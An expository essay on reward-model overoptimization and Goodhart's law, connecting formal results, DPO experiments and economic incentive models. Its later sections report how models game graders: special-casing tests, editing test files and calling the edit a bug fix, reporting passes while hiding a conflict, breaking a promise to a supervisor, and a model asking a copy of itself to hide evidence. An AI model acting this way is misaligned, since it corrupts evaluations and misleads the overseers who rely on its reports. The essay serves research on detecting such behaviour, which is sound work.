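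Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two results about a regulator who accepts only options whose proxy exceeds a cutoff. They assume that the error is independent of the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense and extreme values of the goal are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, the expected goal returns to what it was with no selection as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal instead grows without limit.

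In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied selection by a proxy for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the proxy's error follows a power law, so that its tail shrinks only as some power of its size, stricter selection first raises the expected goal and then lowers it sharply, back to the starting level. They estimated that if the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 keeps the top 0.1%, so it would be far too strict if reward models had power-law errors.

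Selecting answers that score above a cutoff cannot lower their average quality if the scoring error is independent of quality, because a good answer needs less error than a poor one to clear the cutoff. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets this as an exercise. If an experiment finds that heavily selected answers are worse on average than the starting model's, independent noise cannot be the whole explanation, however heavy its tail.

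Heavy tails would also undermine the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, which is to subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward has a heavy tail, a model can gain as much average reward as you like while keeping this divergence close to zero, by occasionally producing an extremely overrated answer. Suppose the errors follow the t-distribution from the table, and the model changes 1 answer in 1,000 to one with an error above 1,000. The average reward rises by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of only about 0.013, but the average quality barely changes because the other 999 answers stay the same. With normal errors of the same variance, a KL divergence that small could raise the average error by at most about 0.28.

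The penalty did little in Gao's experiment either. It raised the proxy score that the language model reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward, so its effect resembled that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Whether reward models have such errors

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's passages. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's and an outlier that could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution.

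Random sampling seldom reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string reached only about 2.2, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. If the model were changed to produce that string 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original would be about 13, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. That is far less reward per unit of KL divergence than ordinary selection gives, and the opposite of what the theory of heavy tails requires.

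*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes widely used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, so it had to introduce heavy tails on purpose to study them.

This evidence concerns the tail of the reward, whereas the theory concerns the tail of the error. Light-tailed rewards strongly suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because two heavy tails could in principle cancel out. The evidence is also weakest for unfamiliar text, which training against a reward model tends to produce. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might find heavy tails, and that OpenAI's reward models might have had them in 2022 even if open ones do not.

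Heavy tails might be more common where a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what he has already seen. The designers' measure underestimated this shift, but its correlation with the goal was 0.8 over 100,000 possible settings of the program. The setting that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. The differences between measure and goal appeared to be heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive but not compelling, which seems right for a model with only one user, whose taste is a single number.

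### Errors that depend on quality

If the errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold reward should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of quality. Training for high error may bring out features that the proxy scores highly and the gold model scores poorly, so the answers with the largest errors would also be bad ones.

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* made a similar objection to the whole approach. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy works in the ordinary cases that led them to choose it and behaves differently elsewhere. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more mannequins than people. An expert's opinion of a research plan is normally informative, but not if the plan contains extremely clever manipulation. Independent random noise describes neither failure well.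 *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that the error won't be independent in real life, since more ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are harder to judge.

Dependence alone is not enough to produce a downturn, however. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyses a goal and an error that are normal and correlated with each other. The expected goal is again a fixed share of the proxy, and the share is now:

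(Var(goal) + Cov) / (Var(goal) + Var(error) + 2 × Cov)

Here Cov is the covariance of the goal and the error. If it is negative enough, the share can be negative too. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the share is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so a proxy of 4 predicts a goal of −1. But the relationship is still a straight line, so the goal cannot rise and then fall as it did in Gao's experiment. With light-tailed errors, that pattern requires the relationship between goal and error to change as the proxy increases, which is extremal failure.

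The same paper sorts the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as the cutoff rises.

| Goal and error | What happens to the expected goal | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, with a heavy-tailed goal and a light-tailed error | It approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | No Goodhart effect |
| Both normal, correlated or not, with the goal varying more than the error | It rises without limit, but the proxy becomes useless for ranking the top options | Benign |
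| Independent, with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error | It stays below its maximum, and can return to its starting level | Weak |
| An exponential goal, with heavy-tailed errors that are largest for poor options | It falls to its minimum | Strong |

The last row rests on a single constructed example. The goal averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and the error has a power-law tail but tends to be larger when the goal is small. In the simplest version, the expected goal above a high cutoff m is about 1/m², or about 0.01 at a cutoff of 10. Surprisingly, the expected goal is even lower when the tail is lighter. If the tail shrinks one power faster, it is about 0.001 at the same cutoff, because an error that large now occurs only when the goal is even closer to zero.

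These papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mean that the goal and the measure are negatively correlated among the selected options. That happens with independent power-law errors, a case the later paper calls weak because the goal never falls below its starting level.

### Training without a separate reward model

Since 2022 many developers have replaced the two-step procedure with direct alignment, which trains the language model on people's comparisons without building a reward model first. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely than it was under the starting model and the other answer less likely. Skipping the reward model may not remove the proxy or the problem it causes.

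Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall when they trained language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. For each, they tried seven strengths of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The goal was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then declined. Models with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the methods, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of pushing them ever further apart.

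Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But Gao's best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than either formula, and it would be unwise to read much into the exact values of a and b.

Because there was no separate proxy to overrate unfamiliar answers, Rafailov and colleagues looked for the cause in the comparisons themselves. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible answers. One person prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared either with the third. DPO's objective depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two, so it reaches its optimum whether the model gives each of them half the time or gives the third answer every time. With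 real prompts, nearly all possible answers are uncompared, like the third. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem with a single comparison, it put substantial probability on sequences that were not in the data.

This is a very pure case of extremal failure, because training moved the model to answers about which the comparisons contained no information. The comparisons were sound for the answers they covered, and noise in the scores did not cause the failure.

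### Longer answers

Answer length is the standard example of a feature that a proxy can overvalue, and Gao and colleagues use it to illustrate two types of failure. As with the invented company's language model, the failure is causal if training makes answers longer without adding the substance that usually comes with length, and extremal if training makes answers longer than any that people compared.

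Suppose each useful point takes about 50 words, and a reward model adds 1 to an answer's score for every 50 words. A 150-word answer with three useful points scores 3. In the causal failure, training teaches the language model to say each thing twice, so the answer has 300 words and scores 6 but still has three useful points. In the extremal failure, training teaches it to include twelve useful points, so the answer has 600 words and scores 12, though the reader may have wanted only five. Researchers can test for the causal failure by padding existing answers with repetition and checking whether their scores rise. They can test for the extremal failure by checking whether score matches quality well among answers of ordinary length but poorly among very long ones.

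Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the same kind of prompts, optimized models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained with DPO wrote longer and longer answers while their true win rate stopped improving.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length explained each model's preferences among answers. For each trained model, they fitted a straight line relating the change in each answer's probability during training to the answer's length. Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more for models with a tight limit on KL divergence. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies on the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred answers.

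They then added a correction for length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but overoptimization remained and may have become worse. Length is therefore only one of the ways training can raise the proxy without furthering the goal. The result also counts against attributing the whole decline to any single feature that people have noticed.

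### The limit set by the number of comparisons

The latest reanalysis, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026), examines how the peak depends on the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula. It starts from an idealized model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of N such draws is on average about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the developers know nothing about the quality of the rest, so they can't expect to gain more than about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations, however hard they optimize. The KL divergence K also limits the gain to at most √(2K).

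The two limits meet when K grows in proportion to log M. Developers who allow less divergence leave some of the information in the comparisons unused, and those who allow more risk overoptimization for no gain. Extra data adds little to the gain. If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. One language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and for each proxy the researchers found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula, which uses the square root of log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A formula with M itself explained only 57.1%, but one with log M explained 99.0%, so this test hardly distinguishes log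 M from its square root. The difference was clearer for the larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the formula with log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

The idealized model explains the height of the peak in gold reward but not the decline after it. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's quality given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared gets an average score. Optimizing against such a proxy would raise the gold reward to a plateau. A real reward model gives high scores to some answers unlike those it was trained on, and the decline begins when optimization finds them. This fits the view that ordinary noise and extrapolation both contribute to the shortfall, and that extrapolation causes the downturn.

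Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written instead of training a language model against the proxy, so the model could not learn the proxy's weaknesses. Like Gao and colleagues, they also used a gold model in place of people.

Gao and colleagues point out that an experiment with a gold model omits a second source of failure, in which the labels themselves depart from what people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, because its judges could not see the difference. If the gold model shared the judges' mistake, that behaviour would count as a success, so the gold reward would keep rising and the curve would show no overoptimization.

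## How to tell whether a language model games its reward on purpose

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy. Whether models can do this yet depends partly on what counts as manipulation, because a model can get an undeserved score in three ways.

A language model can game its reward out of trained habit, because training has reinforced something that the reward overrates. The model need not represent the reward at all. It can also game the reward by grader-following, in which it represents its grader (whatever process scores its output) and does what it believes the grader rewards. Grader-following is a knowing violation when the model has registered that its instructions forbid what it is doing.

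A model can produce the same output whether or not it is gaming its reward on purpose. Suppose a user asks for a program that follows a written description and supplies tests, one of which is wrong. The model may write code that passes the faulty test because training has favoured code that fits tests, or because it has inferred that the tests determine its score. It may also do so despite having noted an instruction to follow the description wherever the two conflict. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to vary what the model believes or what its instructions say, and see whether its behaviour changes.

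| Case | What would show it | Why that might mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained habit | The behaviour stays the same whatever the model believes about its grader, and appears even where nothing is scored | The model may have a belief about the grader that the experiment failed to change |
| Grader-following | The behaviour changes when only the belief about the grader changes, or the model's reasoning mentions the grader | Changing one belief may change others, and models can mention a grader without acting on it |
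| Knowing violation | The behaviour persists after a clear prohibition that the model has registered | The model may have misread the task, or its instructions may conflict |

### A habit that nobody wanted

In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells OpenAI's explanation. The company had built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The models trained on it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to fine-tune new models, which strengthened the habit.

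This is a causal failure, since mentioning a goblin raises the score without improving the answer. OpenAI's account doesn't depend on the models knowing about the reward model, and the goblins appeared in ordinary use, where no one was scoring the answers. A habit is therefore the simplest explanation, although OpenAI worked out the cause afterwards and doesn't report testing what the models believed.

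### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that serves its users and one that follows its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. One way to tell them apart is to write in the prompt that the grader rewards something else, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a case in which a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like obedience to users.

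The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of documents they had generated. These included news articles, memos and style guides, and each took some fact about the grader for granted. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond to it, so they gave the model no behaviour to imitate.

One test used two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred one code style and the users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The test used style choices with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. If both copies use double quotes half the time, the choice doesn't depend on the grader. If the copy that learned the grader likes double quotes uses them 70% of the time, and the copy that learned the users like them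 uses them 30% of the time, the gap of 40 percentage points indicates that the model follows the grader. A gap of 40 points the other way would mean that the model follows its users.

The test must give two authorities conflicting preferences because a model could sensibly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues taught only one authority's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then adopted a style that the documents attributed to European Union law, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. When the preferences conflicted, the test correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models aimed to please, at least on short programming tasks.

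They then tested saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly favoured the grader as the run went on, while its preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

In another evaluation, with more at stake, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late copy broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, but only 9% of the time after learning the reverse. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by almost 70 in the late copy and by about 2 in the early one.

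The 87% was close to the late copy's rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed most when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

Training a model to cheat also seems to make it follow the grader more. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, these versions shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

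These experiments are the best evidence that some models act on beliefs about their graders. However, they used unreleased copies of models and mostly coding tasks, and the researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one authority. In some tests the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them, which would hide any tendency to follow the grader. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim.

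### What a model's reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions the grader. In evaluations designed to bring this out, two saved copies of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

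If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention gaming, that is stronger evidence against deliberate gaming when the task is hard. The *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) from METR, a research organization that tests AI models, describes experiments in which models could use clues. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always revealed to an automated monitor that it had used one. A complicated scheme is therefore likely to show up in the reasoning, but a simple one may not.

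A model's reasoning can be hard to interpret even when it mentions an exploit. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which Thaman takes to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that calls a shortcut legitimate may have misjudged the task rather than knowingly defeated the task's purpose. Training can also make the reasoning misleading, because models penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to write innocent reasoning and still carry out the exploit.

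Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than the signs alone because it shows that the representation influenced what the model did.

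In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports what METR and Redwood Research found about agents that, acting on their own, joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents most often said they joined to learn how their scorer worked.

### Cheating after an instruction not to

If a model cheats only because nobody told it not to, a plain instruction should stop it. METR tried such an instruction in June 2025 in its work on reward hacking by frontier models, and Rogero reproduces the results.

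| What METR added to the prompt | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the result would help research on Alzheimer's disease, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The percentages are round, so the samples were probably small. If each came from 20 runs, the difference between 80% and 70% would be only two runs. The table is therefore good evidence that the instructions didn't stop the behaviour, but weak evidence that any of them made it more or less common. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that o3 did this by far the most, often after being told not to.

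In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini made it easier to tell when a model disobeys an instruction not to cheat. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. No program that followed the description could pass, so every pass counted as cheating. The main prompts told the models to put the description first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of one set of realistic software tasks, though only 2.9% of a set of self-contained algorithm problems. Its methods included special-casing, or writing code that treats the tested inputs differently from all others.

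On another version of the algorithm problems, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time when a looser prompt only asked for a program that followed the description and forbade changes to the tests. With the strict prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. GPT-5's cheating under the looser prompt looks more like a wrong guess about priorities than defiance, since it almost disappeared once the priorities were clear. That explanation is less convincing for o3.

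On realistic tasks of the same kind, however, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even with the strict prompt. The procedure returned failed attempts to the models with the test results. When Zhong and colleagues let a model end the session by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on having no easy way to give up.

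Even when a model has verifiably cheated, it can be unclear whether it knew it was cheating. Claude Opus 4.1 once wrote code that contradicted its task and justified it by citing compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood, and the model they used as a monitor accepted the explanation.

What a model tells the user afterwards is another clue. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also gave models impossible coding tasks and told them not to modify the test file. Three models cheated in a total of 264 episodes, and only 72 of these (27%) ended with a clear explanation of the conflict. Qwen edited the test file in 18 episodes and described the edit as a bug fix. GPT-5.6 never touched the file, but changed its program until the contradictory test passed and then reported that all the tests passed, which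 was true. Leaving out the conflict would suggest concealment in a person, but in a model it might also be a habit, if training has favoured reports of success.

Another kind of evidence is how reward hacking affects the rest of a model's behaviour. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to reward hack in its production training greatly increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had more success when it told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. Whether an exploit was permitted therefore seems to affect what a model learns from it. Rogero notes that this remedy has gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works.

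### How much cheating changes a score

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested the same way. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task rules out, so a model can meet the definition without knowing that it is cheating.

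| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The range is this wide partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

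Cheating distorts other evaluations as well. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks in offensive computer security. Under the baseline prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but cheating contributed to 78 of the 210 passes, and the models honestly solved only 26.1% of the tasks. The gap shows how far a proxy can depart from the goal, but we can't tell from it whether the models cheated out of habit or knowingly broke the rules.

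METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was still partly reassured, because the misbehaviour was open enough to detect. It says it would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

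Gao and colleagues' assumption that models are too weak for adversarial strategies therefore no longer holds. How their curves would change is still unknown, because these studies mostly used automatic tests instead of learned reward models, and none of them plotted a gold reward against KL divergence. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. They cheated more in ImpossibleBench, except among the Claude models, and less in another benchmark, SpecBench.

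### Teachers, genies and language models

The Chicago teachers who corrected their pupils' answers knew that the pupils learned nothing from it. The closest match among models is a knowing violation, most clearly the late copy of o3 that broke its promise, sometimes after acknowledging the conflict in its reasoning. Grader-following on its own is closer to drilling pupils in the format of one test, which a teacher can do in good faith. A habit learned in training resembles a bad teaching method that spreads among schools that copy the highest scorers.

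The match between teachers and models is incomplete. A cheating teacher had a job to protect, and cheating did not rise significantly in classes where low scores posed little threat. A model may get nothing for passing an evaluation, and the result may not lead to further training. It still acts as though the score matters, because training made such behaviour common. The teachers also knew they were cheating however a request was phrased, whereas changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of problems from over 85% to 1%.

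*Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses* (2024), Bridgers and Ullman's commentary on John and colleagues' theory of proxy failure, discusses agents that understand a request and deliberately misinterpret it. For example, a child told to put the tablet down lays it on the table and keeps watching videos. The parent's goal was easy to observe and express, so Bridgers and Ullman argue that a theory in which a measure stands in for an unobservable goal doesn't cover this case. People usually infer the intended meaning without noticing, and the child has inferred it too.

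They contrast a child who looks for loopholes with machines that optimize a formula. Most such machines weren't built to infer what the engineer meant by the formula. Adding caveats doesn't stop a determined child, because each caveat offers a new loophole. Reminding the child of what both sides already understand, by saying "you know what I mean", may work, but it would be useless with a machine that wasn't built to infer intent.

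Language models don't fit neatly on either side of this contrast, because developers optimize them against a formula but people instruct them in words. METR appealed to shared understanding when it asked the model to use only the methods the designer likely intended, and the model reward hacked in 95% of runs. Explaining to GPT-5 what to do about flawed tests nearly eliminated cheating on the algorithm problems. GPT-5.6 behaved like the child with the tablet when it obeyed the ban on editing tests and rewrote its program to fit the faulty test. But this was intentional misunderstanding only if the model had worked out what the user wanted. Asking it what the user wanted would show whether it could work that out, but not whether it had done so while writing the code.

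A sceptic can reply that intent is only a convenient description of the model's behaviour. People say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because this predicts its moves, without supposing that it wants anything. On this view, a model's written plan to fool its grader is more output shaped by training, and a knowing violation is a more complex habit.

The experiments on beliefs answer part of this. The documents about the two authorities were similar in length and tone, so a copy that merely absorbed what it read should not have consistently favoured the grader. The model's information about its grader affected its choices, and the definition of gaming requires only that part of "knowing", not feelings. Jacob and Levitt likewise inferred what teachers knew from answer sheets, without access to their thoughts.

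The sceptic's case is stronger about purpose than about knowledge. When we say a teacher cheated on purpose, we connect the cheating to something she wanted, such as keeping her job. We have much better evidence of what a language model responds to than of what, if anything, it wants.

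## Testing whether one formal model covers both cases

A formal model can describe how a teacher or a language model responds to a measure without considering intent. Economists have built such models for employees, and computer scientists have built them for AI systems. The simplest versions include neither random error nor intent to defeat the measure. If the same equations produce the failures in both cases, those failures don't require random error or intent, though whether shared equations amount to a shared regularity is a separate question.

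### Paying for an imperfect measure

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk. A simple model of this kind, without risk, isolates the effect of distortion.

An employee chooses how much of two actions to do, a = (a1, a2). The goal is f·a = f1 × a1 + f2 × a2, where f lists how much each action contributes to the goal. The measure is g·a, where g lists how much each action raises the measure. Pay is a fixed wage plus b times the measure, and effort costs the employee |a|²/2 = (a1² + a2²)/2. Doing more of the first action raises her pay at a rate of b × g1 and her cost at a rate of a1, so she stops when a1 = b × g1. The same holds for the second action, so a = bg.

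The wage only moves money between employer and employee, so the surplus they share is the goal minus the cost of effort:

surplus = b × (f·g) − b² × |g|²/2

The surplus is largest when b = f·g/|g|². Suppose that the two actions matter equally, f = (1, 1), but the measure captures only the first, g = (1, 0). The best b is then 1, the employee chooses a = (1, 0), and the surplus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If she did one unit of each action, the surplus would reach its maximum, 2 − 1 = 1. In general, the best b achieves a share of the maximum surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle between f and g. Here the angle is 45 degrees, so the share is one half.

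An action that only inflates the measure, such as correcting pupils' answer sheets, has a positive weight in g and zero weight in f. The employee does it because it raises her pay, which is also her reason for every other action.

The same algebra describes a language model trained with a KL penalty. Suppose an answer has two qualities that are independent and normally distributed in the starting model's answers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If training shifts the averages by a, the KL divergence is |a|²/2, the same as the employee's cost of effort. A developer who rewards g·a and subtracts the KL divergence times a penalty strength gets a = g divided by that strength, so halving the penalty has the same effect as doubling the bonus.

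In this model the goal equals b × (f·g), so it rises with b whenever f·g is positive. The surplus falls once b is too high, even with a perfect measure, because the employee is then working harder than the result is worth. For the language model there is no burden of effort to subtract, and the goal rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. That matches the early part of the fitted reward-model curves but not the later decline. Distortion is therefore enough to explain disappointing results in both settings, but not why more pressure makes results worse.

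### Tasks that compete for the same time

In Baker's model, an employee can do more of one action without doing less of another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) do not make that assumption in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their first example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, where critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's sharpest case, a person will work up to some number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. Under a fixed wage, the employer can ask for a sensible division. If the employer instead pays a bonus for one task and cannot measure the other, the worker spends no time on the unmeasured task, however small the bonus, because every hour spent there means less pay. If that task is essential, the work becomes worthless, so a fixed wage is best even for a worker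 who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The customer also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which a contract cannot easily measure.

Their general model allows milder competition between tasks. If the measure contains no noise, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is the value of one more unit minus the value of whatever it displaces. An invented example of a teacher shows how learning can rise and then fall as the bonus grows. With no bonus, she spends 4 hours a week preparing tested skills and 4 preparing discussions. Each step up in the bonus adds 2 hours to the first and, because she is tired, takes 1 hour from the second. If pupils' learning is the product of the two numbers, it goes from 4 × 4 = 16 to 6 × 3 = 18, then to 8 × 2 = 16, 10 × 1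 = 10 and 12 × 0 = 0.

If learning were the sum of the hours instead, it would rise at every step, from 8 to 12. If an hour of discussion counted three times as much as an hour of tested skills, learning would fall at every step, first from 16 to 15. The goal can fall because the tasks compete. In this example, the rise before the fall also depends on the goal needing some of both tasks, which makes the unmeasured task more valuable as it gets scarcer.

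### Leaving something out of the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the idea of competing uses to AI systems. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world. More of each is better, but they draw on a limited resource. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. The model needs neither a wage nor a worker who chooses. It assumes only that the robot moves the world, by some route, towards the highest possible proxy value.

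They proved that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, shifting a little of the resource from it to a rewarded attribute would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

A small example has two attributes, s1 and s2, with s1 + s2 = 2. The goal is U = ln s1 + ln s2, and the proxy rewards only s1, which starts at 0.5. The example fits a teacher and a language model equally well. The teacher divides 2 hours between tested subjects (s1) and untested subjects (s2). The language model divides a 200-word answer between supporting detail (s1) and warnings about exceptions (s2), both measured in hundreds of words, and the reward model scores only the detail.

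| Teacher: tested and untested hours | Answer: words of detail and of warnings | U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 50 and 150 | −0.29 |
| 1 and 1 | 100 and 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 150 and 50 | −0.29 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 190 and 10 | −1.66 |
| 1.99 and 0.01 | 199 and 1 | −3.92 |

The proxy keeps rising down the table, while U rises to a peak and then falls without limit. This happens even though every score is correct, and it does not require anyone to know that the untested subjects or the warnings matter. The teacher may be responding to a bonus, and the answers may have changed because training favoured detail. Best-of-n would produce the same pattern without changing anyone's behaviour, by picking the most detailed answer from a large enough pool.

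The location of the peak depends on sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for the gain in the goal from putting slightly more of the resource into an attribute. At the start, an extra bit of s1 is worth 1/0.5 = 2 and an extra bit of s2 only 1/1.5 = 0.67, so rewarding s1 is right. The two are equal at s1 = 1, and beyond that the proxy still rewards s1 although an extra bit of s2 is worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the example of a recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. Overall value rose and then fell, whichever pair of attributes the proxy rewarded.

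The example depends on a shared budget. Correcting an answer sheet takes a few minutes and hardly reduces what pupils learn, so the omitted-attribute model does not explain the hypothetical teacher who cheats. Baker's model covers her better. A language model that repeats itself to lengthen an answer does not displace anything either, unless the reader's time counts as the budget.

### When the decline is certain

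Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave a condition, compactness, under which optimizing a proxy must eventually push the goal below any given level. Compactness roughly means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts resources or leads to a bad outcome. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

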